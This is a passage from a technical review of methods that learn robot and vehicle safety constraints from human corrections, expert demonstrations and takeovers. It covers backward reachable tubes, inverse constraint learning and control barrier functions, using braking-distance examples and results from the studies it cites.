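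When the robot leaves the safe region, the person can press an emergency stop, which resets the robot without changing the constraint. The method learns nothing from these stops, although the person is most certain of danger when pressing one. In the driving example, the method could at least infer from a stop that the instructor's minimum gap was larger than the gap the car had left.

### Safety, taste and missing features

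The program is given the task cost $J$ and treats everything else the person wants as part of the safety constraint. In one pouring trial, the arm could already pour into the sink after three corrections, but the student disliked the height and angle and made two more. The learned safety constraint therefore included those preferences. This is harmless with a watering pot, but a planner must never violate a constraint, so a limit that records someone's taste could prevent the robot from making a useful motion. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* criticizes several other methods for requiring task and safety to be separated in advance, and considers it more realistic to assume an unknown mixture of objectives.

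The features limit what the robot can learn from corrections, however many it receives. For the drone, engineers placed 20 bump-shaped functions at the gate's approximate distance from the start, ten spaced evenly over a fixed range of sideways positions and ten over a fixed range of heights. Because the engineers had supplied the distance, the students only had to show where in those ranges the opening was. For pouring, the water was too difficult to describe, so the features covered only the position and tilt of the robot's hand. The learned constraint is therefore the same for a full pot and a nearly empty one.

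Xie and colleagues show how to detect when the person's constraint lies outside the family the program considers. They prove that if all the acceptable weights are outside the starting box, the remaining region shrinks onto the edge of the box. For example, an instructor who wants 2.5 metres for cyclists would keep pushing the guess towards its upper limit of 2. If the guess is very close to an edge after $K-1$ corrections, the program reports that the box is probably wrong. In a pendulum test with a box that was too small, the program stopped after seven corrections, with its guess moving towards the edge.

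This warning is useful, but it doesn't prove that no constraint of the chosen form fits the person. The proof describes the region after infinitely many corrections, while the program has to decide after a limited number. An instructor whose true minimum is 1.99 metres could trigger the same alarm. More importantly, the theorem assumes that suitable weights exist somewhere, even if outside the box, so it doesn't cover the case where a feature is missing and no weights are right.

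Suppose the instructor wants 1.2 metres on dry roads and 1.8 on wet ones, but the constraint has no feature for rain. Whenever the guess lies between these values, the instructor steers closer on dry roads and further away on wet ones. The region then shrinks to a point somewhere between 1.2 and 1.8. This point is far from either edge of the box, so the alarm doesn't go off. The car leaves more room than necessary on dry roads and too little on wet ones.

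## Whether a learned constraint marks failure or the point of no return

A vehicle's stopping distance, $v^2/2b$, depends on both its speed $v$ and its braking deceleration $b$. At 10 m/s, a small car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop, while a loaded van that can brake at only 2.5 m/s² needs 20 metres. If both are heading for the same wall, the van reaches the point of no return 10 metres farther from the wall than the car does.

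Control engineers distinguish two sets of states. The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as touching the wall. The backward reachable tube (BRT) contains every state from which the vehicle can no longer avoid failure, including those in the failure set. The car and the van have the same failure set but different BRTs.

Engineers would usually prefer to learn the failure set, because they can calculate any vehicle's backward reachable tube (BRT) from it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that inverse constraint learning, which infers constraints from safe demonstrations, recovers the BRT instead.

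### A game between a policy and a constraint

Inverse constraint learning starts with a known reward and recordings of an expert who earned it safely. It then looks for rewarding behaviour that the expert avoided. If the expert drives round an area even though the straight line to the goal is quicker, that area is probably off limits.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, set this up as a game with two players. In round $i$, the policy player finds the most rewarding policy that the current constraint $c_i$ allows:

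$$\pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c_i) \le J(\pi_E, c_i),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The constraint player then picks the function that penalizes all the policies so far as heavily as possible compared with the expert:

$$c_{i+1} = \arg\max_{c} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j \le i} \big(J(\pi_j, c) - J(\pi_E, c)\big) - R(c).$$

Here $T$ is the length of an episode and $R$ is a regularizer that keeps the choice stable between rounds. In a simulator without a constraint, the first policy might drive straight through the wall. The expert never does, so the next constraint penalizes those states, and the policy has to find another route.

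Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, at least one of the constraints leads to a policy that earns as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe. The guarantee covers the policy's behaviour on that task but doesn't establish that the constraint is correct. If two constraints differ only in states that the expert never visits, the demonstrations don't determine which one is right.

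### Why safe driving cannot separate the two sets

The failure set $\mathcal{F}$ and its BRT are a pair of this kind. Qadri and colleagues compare two experts who maximize the same objective, one staying out of $\mathcal{F}$ and the other staying out of $\text{BRT}(\mathcal{F})$. They state a lemma that both problems have the same optimal policies.

A policy that stays out of the BRT also stays out of the failure set, because the failure set is part of the BRT. A policy that never fails also never enters the BRT, because failure would then be unavoidable. Both rules therefore allow the same policies. For example, two optimal drivers will drive identically even if one thinks only about avoiding a wall and the other thinks about the distance needed to stop before it.

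When there are disturbances such as wind, the BRT includes every state from which the worst possible disturbance would cause a failure. A driver could enter such a state in ordinary wind and still avoid failure, so the lemma only holds for experts who guard against the worst case.

The lemma leaves open which of the two sets the game returns. Qadri and colleagues answer this with a theorem about a single round. The learner starts without a constraint and gets a bonus for varied behaviour, so it visits every state at least occasionally. The expert gets the same bonus and visits every state outside the BRT, but none inside it. The best classifier for telling their states apart is

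$$\hat{c}(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ measures how often each of them visits the state $s$. If the learner visits a state five times as often as the expert, the value is about 1.6. Inside the BRT the expert's frequency is zero, so the value is infinite. It is finite everywhere else, so the states with an infinite value are exactly the BRT.

The theorem assumes a perfect solver and an expert who eventually visits every safe state, which real drivers don't do. A driver who never brakes harder than 2 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop from 10 m/s, and so will never be closer to the wall than that at that speed, even in a car that could stop in 10 metres. The classifier would mark the 15 metres in between as unsafe at that speed, just as it marks the wall. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee and suggest combining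 demonstrations from many tasks. The theorem therefore describes a best case, and in practice the learned constraint may also include much of the expert's caution.

### Two simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car driving around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. They collected demonstrations for about 200 pairs of start and goal positions, ran Kim and colleagues' method on them, and compared the result with a BRT that a standard solver had calculated on a grid of eight million points.

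They did this for an agile car and a sluggish one. Both had a basic forward speed of 0.6. The agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction, so it could reverse at 0.9. The sluggish car could change its speed by only 0.7, so it could reverse at 0.1, and it also turned more slowly. Disturbances could push either car at up to about 0.85, so the agile car can always back away when it faces the obstacle, and its BRT is hardly larger than the obstacle. The sluggish car has to turn away early, so its BRT is clearly larger.

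The learned constraint resembled the BRT in both cases and grew when the car became less agile. A method that recovered the failure set would have produced the same shape both times, because the obstacle hadn't changed. This is good evidence that the method learned the BRT, but it is mostly visual. The study also gives accuracy scores, but the caption describes them as a comparison with the failure set. If the caption is correct, the scores don't measure how well the constraint matches the BRT.

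The distinction is easy to miss because, as Qadri and colleagues note, earlier studies commonly used agile systems, like the car, for which the failure set and the BRT almost coincide. For slower systems, the result can be useful, since the game offers a way to estimate a BRT when nobody can write down the failure set. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses this approach to train barrier functions.

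### Moving the boundary to another vehicle

Qadri and colleagues analysed what happens when a learned constraint is used on a system with different dynamics, but ran no experiment on it. They conclude that a constraint learned from a very agile system can safely train a sluggish one, because that constraint is nearly the failure set. A constraint learned from a sluggish system makes an agile one too cautious or leaves it with no permitted route.

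The braking example shows that the outcome also depends on how engineers use the constraint. Suppose a program has learned from the small car that a vehicle at speed $v$ must stay at least $v^2/10$ metres from the wall. If engineers install this in the van as a filter that brakes at the last permitted moment, the van starts braking 10 metres from the wall and hits it at

$$\sqrt{10^2 - 2 \times 2.5 \times 10} \approx 7.1 \text{ m/s},$$

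or about 25 km/h.

If they instead train the van's policy never to enter the forbidden region, the van can be safe. It has to learn to start braking 20 metres from the wall, because otherwise it will later be too close for its speed. When it brakes from there, its squared speed at distance $d$ is $5d$, and the constraint allows $10d$, so it stays within the limit throughout. The van is not overcautious either, although Qadri and colleagues predict excess caution when a constraint is moved from a moderately agile system to a sluggish one. Their argument only shows that the van will avoid *at least* the states it needs to. The policy still has to learn the van's braking distance, from a model or by trial and error.

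Conversely, if a small car uses the van's boundary, it brakes at 20 metres and stops 10 metres short of the wall. This is safe but wasteful, and in a narrow street it could keep the car from getting anywhere.

Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set by collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. At 10 m/s, combining the car's and van's constraints would give a boundary 10 metres from the wall, the same as the car's alone. Slow driving would help more. At 1 m/s the car's BRT starts only 10 centimetres from the wall, so an expert who creeps up to the wall shows fairly precisely where it is.

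Another option is to learn the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics, as Chirra and colleagues did when they transferred a cost function from a simple robot to a four-legged one. Rules about the order and duration of events may also transfer well. *ILCL* (2025) learns such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements with words such as "always" and "until". In new environments, its average violation rate was 7.8%, while nearly all the methods it was compared with exceeded 85.9%. However, the test changed the environment, which is a different challenge from a change in dynamics such as weaker brakes.

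Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, avoid confusing failure with the point of no return by giving the program the vehicle's dynamics. If an expert's route is optimal, any route that the vehicle could physically follow and that scores better on the expert's objective must break the unknown constraint somewhere. The program samples many such routes, divides the space into cells, and looks for cells that are unsafe in every possible explanation of the data. The true failure set is one of those explanations, so if it lines up with the cells, every cell the program finds is inside it, and the result leaves out the stopping distance around it. However, the program can only confirm an outer shell of the failure set, no thicker than the distance the vehicle covers in one time step, which is 1 metre at 10 m/s and ten steps a second.

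### What a successful rescue proves

The distinction Qadri and colleagues draw supports an inference about interventions, though they make no claims about interventions themselves. If an instructor takes over 20 metres from the wall and the small car stops in time, the car was outside the BRT at the takeover, at least for that instructor in those conditions. A blocker trained on the takeover would still learn to treat that state as unsafe. A boundary learned from successful rescues therefore lies outside the BRT, at a distance that depends on the instructor's caution and trust in the agent.

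An instructor who allows one second to react steps in 10 metres earlier than the brakes require:

| At 10 m/s | Small car | Loaded van |
|---|---|---|
| BRT begins | 10 m from the wall | 20 m from the wall |
| Instructor steps in | 20 m from the wall | 30 m from the wall |

The instructor's boundary for the car is the same as the van's point of no return. A filter trained on takeovers in the car and installed in the van would therefore barely stop it, and might pass a test. But there would be no room for the one-second delay that the instructor had allowed for. If the filter reacted half a second late, the van would hit the wall at 5 m/s.

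Data from McPherson and colleagues are consistent with this. They recorded 440 interventions by people watching simulated robots approach an obstacle. In 397 of them, the robot could still have avoided the obstacle by steering well. In 115, it could have avoided an obstacle twice the size. The boundary at which people intervened also varied. Three people's boundaries were close to the physical limit, three were close to the boundary for the larger obstacle, and five had a different shape that reflected a preference for gradual, early turns. A critic that predicts takeovers would learn these differences too.

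The other 43 interventions came when even perfect steering could not have guaranteed avoiding a crash. In real driving, some of these would end in a crash, but that wouldn't prove the state was unrecoverable, because a quicker instructor might have saved the car. A successful rescue is also limited evidence, because the agent might not have been able to do what the instructor did.

Rescues at several speeds could help engineers separate caution from braking. If the instructor assumes a braking strength $b$ and allows a reaction time $t$, they step in at a distance of

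$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + vt.$$

Takeovers at 20 metres from 10 m/s and at 60 metres from 20 m/s imply that $b$ is 5 m/s² and $t$ is one second. Engineers could then replace $b$ with the van's value and keep $t$. This only works if the instructor's caution doesn't change with speed. The estimated $b$ reflects what the instructor believes about the brakes, so the recording of what happened after the takeover is a better guide to how the vehicle brakes.

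### Whether varied tasks remove needless caution

A constraint that forbids everything the expert didn't do is of little use for a new task. Kim and colleagues showed this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. From demonstrations of only one route, the program learned walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate constraints and combining them didn't work either. When the program learned one constraint from all ten tasks together, it approximately recovered the maze.

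The theoretical guarantees require far more variety. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, identifying a constraint exactly takes as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and each expert must give up some reward because of the constraint. Even the four-by-four grid with fire from Prakash and colleagues' study would need 64 policies. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too strong a goal and prove a weaker result, that the learned constraint works well on average for new tasks of the same kind. The number of tasks in their formula grows with $(2T)^2/\epsilon^2$, where $T$ is the episode length and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. For 100-step episodes and an error of 0.1, that is four million, before a constant and a logarithmic factor. The maze needed only ten tasks, so the formula probably greatly overestimates the number needed for similar problems.

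Chou and colleagues counted the possible constraints in a grid of 25 cells, each either safe or unsafe. One demonstration, together with the more efficient routes it ruled out, left 11,648 possibilities, and four demonstrations left three. No further task could have separated those three, because every more efficient route passed through both or neither of the two cells still in doubt.

Varied tasks therefore narrow a constraint if they take the expert into the disputed states. They don't help if the expert has a consistent habit. For example, a driver who brakes gently on every route provides no evidence that harder braking is allowed.

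### Unsafe examples from a model

The game also needs a learner that tries out forbidden behaviour, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) replaces these trials with imagined ones. Its method, CF-KKT, learns a dynamics model from safe demonstrations alone, then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and predicts the results over several steps. If a changed sequence has a higher predicted reward than the expert's own, including an estimate of the reward still to come, the method treats it as unsafe, because an optimal expert would otherwise have chosen it. A second part of the training uses mathematical conditions that an optimal, constraint-respecting trajectory should satisfy.

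Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that learned from an additional 200,000 steps of possibly unsafe behaviour. On five simulated robots, policies trained with CF-KKT's constraint had 35 to 97% fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE's. On a four-legged robot called BlockedAnt, for example, violations fell from 82 to 15 steps per thousand. This is a large improvement with less data, but 15 violations per thousand steps is still far too many for a real vehicle.

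In four simple mazes, CF-KKT's map of the unsafe area also overlapped better with the true one, scoring 0.71 on average compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, where 1 is a perfect match. But this test provides little evidence about the point of no return, because the researchers evaluated the maps at zero speed, where the failure set and the BRT coincide because a stationary robot can stay where it is. They also set the threshold so that every map marked 15% of positions as unsafe, so the test can't show whether a method generally forbids too much. CF-KKT's training loss could also blur the boundary, because it raises the average cost of a whole imagined sequence, including any safe steps before the violation. Zhang and colleagues report that many of the states in these sequences really were unsafe, which limits this blurring. They also acknowledge that the method depends on a known reward and on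 a model that stays accurate away from the demonstrations.

Under much stricter conditions, a single intervention can reveal the failure set itself. In *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), robots watch a teammate whose safety filter changes its actions as little as possible to keep it clear of an obstacle. The direction of the change shows which way the obstacle lies, and the filter's known rule for how fast the teammate may approach gives the distance. For a round obstacle of known size, one correction is enough. The observers must know the filter's rule, the teammate's dynamics and the action the teammate would have taken without the filter. In a takeover log, engineers often have the agent's intended action and may know the dynamics, but they don't know the person's rule. People also rarely make the smallest correction that would work, so an instructor may brake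 hard because a wall is close or because they are nervous.

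## Barrier functions and safety filters fitted to human data

Nguyen and colleagues' robots observe a teammate that follows a rule about how fast it may approach an obstacle. Engineers often write such rules with a control barrier function (CBF), a function $h$ that is non-negative in the states where they want to keep the system. The Atari blocker and MBHI are also safety filters, trained on people's blocking decisions, but they only classify situations as safe or unsafe. A CBF also limits how quickly $h$ may fall toward zero, so the filter can start correcting gently before the system reaches the limit.

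### The rate condition and the smallest correction

A CBF needs a model of how the system moves. In the usual form, the state $x$ changes at the rate $f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the action, $f$ is the motion that would happen anyway and $g$ is the effect of the action. The function $h$ is a CBF if every state in the region of interest has at least one available action with

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

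The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes under the action. On the right, $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, such as $\alpha(h) = \kappa h$ with $\kappa > 0$. So $h$ may fall quickly while it is large, but it must stop falling when it reaches zero and must rise if it is negative. A system that starts with $h \ge 0$ and always meets this condition never leaves the safe set.

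At each step, the filter looks for the action closest to the proposed one that meets the condition:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u - u_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Because the condition is linear in $u$, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. If the proposed action already meets the condition, the filter does not change it.

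For a car at speed $v$ that is $d$ metres from a wall and can brake at $b$, a natural choice is $h = d - v^2/2b$, the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. With $\alpha(h) = \kappa h$, the condition limits the car's acceleration $a$ to

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1\right).$$

The table shows what happens at 10 m/s if the brakes can manage 5 m/s², $\kappa$ is 1 per second, and the pupil wants to speed up at 1 m/s²:

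| Distance to the wall | $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² | speeds up at 1 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 | holds its speed |
| 14 m | 4 m | −3 m/s² | brakes at 3 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | brakes as hard as it can |

A smaller $\kappa$ makes the filter intervene earlier. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the car would already have to brake at 2.5 m/s² when it was 20 metres away, although the safe set would be the same.

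The distance $d$ alone also separates safe positions from the wall, but it isn't a CBF for this car. When the car is five metres from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s, $d$ shrinks by 10 metres a second whatever the pupil does with the pedals, so no action meets the CBF condition. A classifier trained only on labels can easily learn a function like $d$.

### A barrier around the demonstrations

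Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) avoid it in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* by including the rate condition in training. They start with recorded state-action pairs from an expert who stayed safe. They draw a small ball around each recorded state, and the union of the balls is the region in which they trust the data. They then sample points from a thin layer just outside that region and treat these as unsafe.

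Training asks for three things: $h$ should be clearly positive at the expert's states and clearly negative in the layer, and the expert's own actions should meet the rate condition with something to spare. For a neural network with weights $\theta$, this becomes a sum of hinge losses, where $[z]_+$ means the larger of $z$ and zero:

$$\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{\text{expert}} [\gamma_s - h(x_i)]_+ + \lambda_u \sum_{\text{layer}} [h(x_j) + \gamma_u]_+ + \lambda_d \sum_{\text{expert}} [\gamma_d - q(x_i, u_i)]_+.$$

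Here $q(x,u) = \nabla h(x) \cdot (f(x) + g(x)u) + \alpha(h(x))$, which is non-negative when the action meets the rate condition. The constants $\gamma$ are the margins, and the $\lambda$s weight the parts.

Nobody has judged whether the points in the layer are unsafe. They count as unsafe only because the expert's data end there, so the barrier also reflects the expert's habits and caution. Constraints learned through inverse constraint learning can do the same.

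The layer can also mark safe areas as unsafe. If the expert drives in circles, the region around the data is a ring, and the layer covers its inner edge as well as its outer one, even though the middle may be safe. Robey and colleagues therefore let engineers leave out the inner points if a vehicle starting in the middle would have to cross the ring before reaching any danger, since the barrier would still stop it on the way.

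### What the guarantee requires

Robey and colleagues prove that a function that meets these requirements at the sampled points is a valid CBF in the whole region around the data. Suppose $q$ is at least $\gamma_d$ at every recorded state, and can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If every state $x$ in the region lies within $\varepsilon$ of a recorded one, then

$$q(x) \ge \gamma_d - L\varepsilon,$$

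which is non-negative as long as $\varepsilon \le \gamma_d / L$. Similar arguments keep $h$ positive in the inner part of the region and negative throughout the layer.

The engineers have to know the dynamics exactly, because $f$ and $g$ appear in the rate condition and the theorem doesn't allow for errors in them. They also have to make sure that the region around the data lies within the real safe set, so they must know the basic limit, such as how close two aircraft may come.

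The guarantee requires dense data. If, for illustration, $\gamma_d$ is 0.1 and $L$ is 2, every state must be within 0.05 of a recorded one. Covering a region one unit across then takes on the order of $20^2 = 400$ samples in two dimensions and $20^6 = 64$ million in six. Robey and colleagues point out that in practice the expert's driving concentrates on a small part of the state space, which reduces the number of samples needed. It also limits the guarantee to that part.

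A formula gives the bound $L$ when $h$ is a weighted sum of fixed features. When $h$ is a neural network, Robey and colleagues knew of no general way to bound how fast its gradient changes, other than sampling that rate after training.

The need for smoothness also shrinks the safe set. A smooth function can't jump from clearly positive to clearly negative, so training has to drop the requirement that $h$ be positive at expert states close to the layer. In a planar test system, the data covered a ring between radii of about 0.13 and 0.47, but $h$ was positive only between 0.23 and 0.40, roughly half the area the expert had shown to be safe. The real safe set was far larger than the ring. Robey and colleagues verified that every condition of the theorem held on this system.

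Their other test used two simulated aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. One data set came from an automatic controller started from 400 random positions, the other from people who steered both aircraft in a browser game. Barriers trained on either data set kept the aircraft apart when they started facing each other on a circle. Robey and colleagues give no collision rate over more flights. They also didn't have the proof, because the barrier was a neural network.

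The players in this test mainly supplied examples of how to steer away from each other. The unsafe points came directly from the known limit and were all the positions in which the aircraft were less than 0.55 units apart. So the test shows that human steering is good enough for the rate condition, but it doesn't show that a barrier can recover a limit that only the human knows.

### Unsafe labels from what the expert avoided

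When nobody can write down the safety limit, *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses a learned constraint to label states as unsafe. Its method, ICL-CBF, assumes that engineers have a reference controller that performs the task without regard for safety.

ICL-CBF uses a version of Kim and colleagues' game between a policy and a constraint. The policy is the reference controller with a filter that enforces the current constraint, and the constraint is a neural network. After several rounds, ICL-CBF records new trajectories of the reference controller without a filter. It labels each recorded state unsafe if the constraint network's score exceeds a threshold $\delta$, then fits a barrier to those labels with the same three kinds of loss that Robey and colleagues use.

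An ideal version of this game recovers the BRT. This is inconvenient for transferring a constraint to another vehicle, but it is the right set for a barrier function because some action can always keep the system safe outside the BRT, so the rate condition may hold there.

The researchers tested ICL-CBF on four simulated systems: a point that can move in any direction, an inverted pendulum, a car that steers at a fixed speed, and a quadrotor that starts at a steep tilt and must not hit the ground. The demonstrations came from controllers with their own barrier, not from people. The table compares ICL-CBF with ROCBF, a follow-up to Robey and colleagues' method that treats expert states at the edge of the data as unsafe, and with a barrier trained on the true labels. Each entry gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, then the percentage that reached the goal.

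| System | ICL-CBF | ROCBF | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car | 1.8 / 97.6 | 69.3 / 6.4 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 / 77.2 | 75.0 / 0 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

On the first three systems, the learned labels were almost as good as the true ones. ROCBF did far worse on the car and the quadrotor, but it had less information because it does not use the reference controller.

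The quadrotor crashed in about one run in six. With true labels it crashed in one in 67, so most of the crashes came from the learned constraint rather than the barrier fitted to it. Part of the problem was that, to save time, the program searched a grid of possible actions for one the constraint allowed instead of retraining the barrier in every round. Without this shortcut, training took about a quarter longer and the crash rate fell to 9.3%.

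The same experiment also compared the barrier with a plain one-step check, which is rare. For the check, the quadrotor used the constraint network alone and took the allowed action closest to the reference controller's. It crashed in 32% of runs with a coarse grid of actions and 24% with a fine one, compared with 17% with the barrier. The rate condition may explain only part of this difference, because results varied widely between runs and the barrier could choose actions more precisely than either grid.

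ICL-CBF is also very sensitive to the threshold $\delta$, which the researchers set between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the system. They recommend trying several values and keeping the one that performs best in validation. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot with an unknown limit, a person would have to recognise the violations in order to count them.

In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) learn a barrier from recordings of where the expert went, without the reference controller or the expert's actions. Their method treats everything the expert did as safe and everything the learning robot does as unsafe, and fits a barrier that separates the two while the robot learns to imitate the expert. The second assumption is false for much of what the robot does, and increasingly so as the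 robot improves.

On a real robot, with obstacles in positions not used in training, two versions of the method had no collisions in 20 runs each, while the same two learning algorithms without a barrier collided in 6 and 10 of their 20 runs. Twenty runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. The version that planned ahead reached the goal 13 times. The version that learned a policy directly reached it only once, and a robot that makes little progress has fewer chances to collide. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier can block safe behaviour if the expert's recordings cover only a few of the ways to do the task.

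### Labels that spread back from a collision

A collision is a much more reliable label than a gap in the data, but it marks only the last moment. The steps before it are ambiguous, because at some point during them the collision became unavoidable. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) leaves those steps unlabelled and uses the barrier to classify them.

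In their data, states from runs without a collision are labelled safe and the collision is labelled unsafe. The nine steps before a collision, a little under two seconds in simulation, have no label at first. A second network, the actor, learns to propose the safest action in each state. The program then marks an unlabelled state as safe if the actor's action leads to a state that has a positive barrier value and resembles the training data, and as unsafe otherwise. As training goes on, the unsafe labels can spread backwards from the collision until they reach a state with a way out.

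Early in training, the barrier may happen to be positive in a region the data doesn't cover. Without the requirement that the next state resemble the data, any state with a path into that region would count as safe.

The actor also allows the data to come from drivers of mixed quality. The definition requires the rate condition to hold only for the best available action, but Robey and colleagues require it for every recorded action. People who drive the same stretch on different days brake at different points, and requiring even the latest braking to meet the condition distorts $h$. Yu and colleagues apply the condition to the actor's action instead.

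Yu and colleagues tested their method on a Freight, a wheeled research robot, which had to get past moving pedestrians while driving no faster than 0.22 m/s. They trained it on 40 minutes of manual driving, including about 25 minutes of deliberate failures. In 30 test runs, the robot succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 46.7% for a standard neural barrier trained on the same driving and 80 to 86.7% for three ordinary navigation programs. They report success rates and not violation rates, but they attribute all of their method's failures to pedestrians who moved in ways the training data didn't contain.

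The method does much better than the standard barrier, but it beats the best navigation program by only two runs out of 30, which could easily be luck. It also depends on failures that can be staged without serious risk. Letting a slow robot get too close to a colleague in a laboratory is acceptable, but nobody will collect 25 minutes of failures with a car on a public road.

### What takeovers would add

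None of these four studies fitted a barrier to takeovers. Yu and colleagues come closest because a person drove the robot, but that person drove the whole time and never had to overrule an agent.

Takeovers would supply some of what the other data lack. A careful expert spends most of the time far from danger, so safe demonstrations give little information about where the limit is. An agent that is still learning repeatedly drifts towards the limit, and the overseer's reaction marks a point near it. Robey and colleagues advise that experts should show how to move away from the unsafe set, because such actions satisfy the rate condition by a wide margin and allow a smoother $h$. The overseer's actions after a takeover demonstrate this from a state the expert would never have entered.

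Expert Intervention Learning divides an episode into three parts, which would match the three losses. Uninterrupted driving gives states where $h$ should be positive, the last stretch before the takeover gives states where it should be negative, and the overseer's recovery gives actions for the rate condition. The third loss would have to exclude the agent's own actions in the stretch before the takeover, since those led towards the danger.

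The trouble is that the labels then depend on a person. Suppose an instructor always leaves an extra second on top of the braking distance. The fitted barrier would be close to

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b} - v \cdot (1\ \text{second}),$$

and this is a perfectly valid CBF. A car can always keep that extra distance, so the rate condition holds and nothing in the training reveals that the extra second was caution and not physics. The filter will enforce it on every driver from then on.

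Unsafe states labelled as safe are easier to find than safe states labelled as unsafe, which is an advantage over a plain classifier. Suppose the instructor was looking at a phone while the car came within 8 metres of the wall at 10 m/s, and the log counts those steps as safe. If the car needs 10 metres to stop, it can't avoid the wall from there, so no function can be positive at 8 metres, negative at the wall and meet the rate condition all the way between them. Given dense data and a correct model of the brakes, some loss will remain after training, and engineers can look up the steps where it occurs.

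This check finds misses only when the laws of motion make failure certain. If the instructor overlooked a pass that was too close to a cyclist but didn't end in a collision, the barrier will fit the wrong label with no sign of a conflict. Training doesn't flag wrong labels by itself either. Hinge losses let training violate some constraints to satisfy others, so with enough wrong labels, the total loss may be lowest when $h$ stays positive too close to the wall.

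### One operator, several margins

The constant $\kappa$ in the car example shows that a barrier's behaviour depends on more than the safe set. Two people could agree on where the limit is and still want the filter to intervene at different times. In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, Zhang and Tron (2026) let an operator teach this part of the barrier by feel.

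The operator flies a drone with a stylus that can push back against the hand. A filter computes an action that would satisfy the barrier, and the stylus pushes with a force proportional to the difference between that action and the operator's. This force only guides the operator. The drone still carries out the operator's command, so the guarantee that comes with a CBF doesn't apply.

A drone's motors change its acceleration, which affects its distance to an obstacle only after a delay. Zhang and Tron therefore use a condition on the second derivative, with $h$ as the distance to the obstacle minus a fixed safe distance:

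$$\ddot{h} \ge -k_1 h - k_2 \dot{h}.$$

The gain $k_1$ weights the remaining clearance $h$, and $k_2$ weights the speed of approach. For a drone flying straight at a wall at speed $v$, the condition limits its acceleration to $k_1 h - k_2 v$. With 4 metres of clearance, a speed of 2 m/s and a $k_2$ of 2, the limit is 0 if $k_1$ is 1 and −2 m/s² if $k_1$ is 0.5. If the operator commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², halving $k_1$ triples the force on the hand, from 1 unit to 3, without changing the safe distance.

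Few people could choose such gains directly. In the study, the operator flies once with standard gains, then watches a replay while feeling the forces again, and turns them up or down at a few moments. The program fills in the forces between these edits and finds the gains whose computed forces best match the edited ones. Different kinds of obstacle can have different gains.

On the recorded simulator flight used for learning, one pair of gains for all obstacles reduced the mean squared error between the computed and preferred forces by 19%, and separate gains for the two most relevant kinds of obstacle reduced it by 23%. Zhang and Tron attribute the remaining error to the operator's edits, which varied from moment to moment in ways a few fixed gains can't reproduce.

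In a test on a real drone, the operator asked for a stronger push near one obstacle, a weaker one near another and none near a third, and the learned gains roughly matched these requests. This shows that one person may want different margins around different obstacles in the same room. Zhang and Tron did not compare margins between people and leave a user study to future work, so the differences between the supervisors McPherson and colleagues studied are better evidence of how much margins vary from person to person.

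Giving one obstacle no push is somewhat suspect. An operator who is flying the drone can choose to switch off a warning, but if engineers copied the same gains into a filter that controls the drone, they would remove the protection around that obstacle for everyone. A physical minimum would prevent this, as with Marta and colleagues' shield.

### A limit given as a picture

All these methods fix the constraint during training. *AnySafe* describes a filter that takes the constraint at run time, as a photograph of what must not happen. For example, a user who wants to keep sweets out of one corner of a table shows the robot a picture of sweets in that corner.

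The filter uses a world model's compressed representation to compare the current camera image with a picture of the failure, and treats them as the same failure if they are similar enough. During training, the program picks random images from its own recordings as the forbidden outcome and learns to avoid each one. It computes when the failure becomes unavoidable, so the picture only has to show the failure itself.

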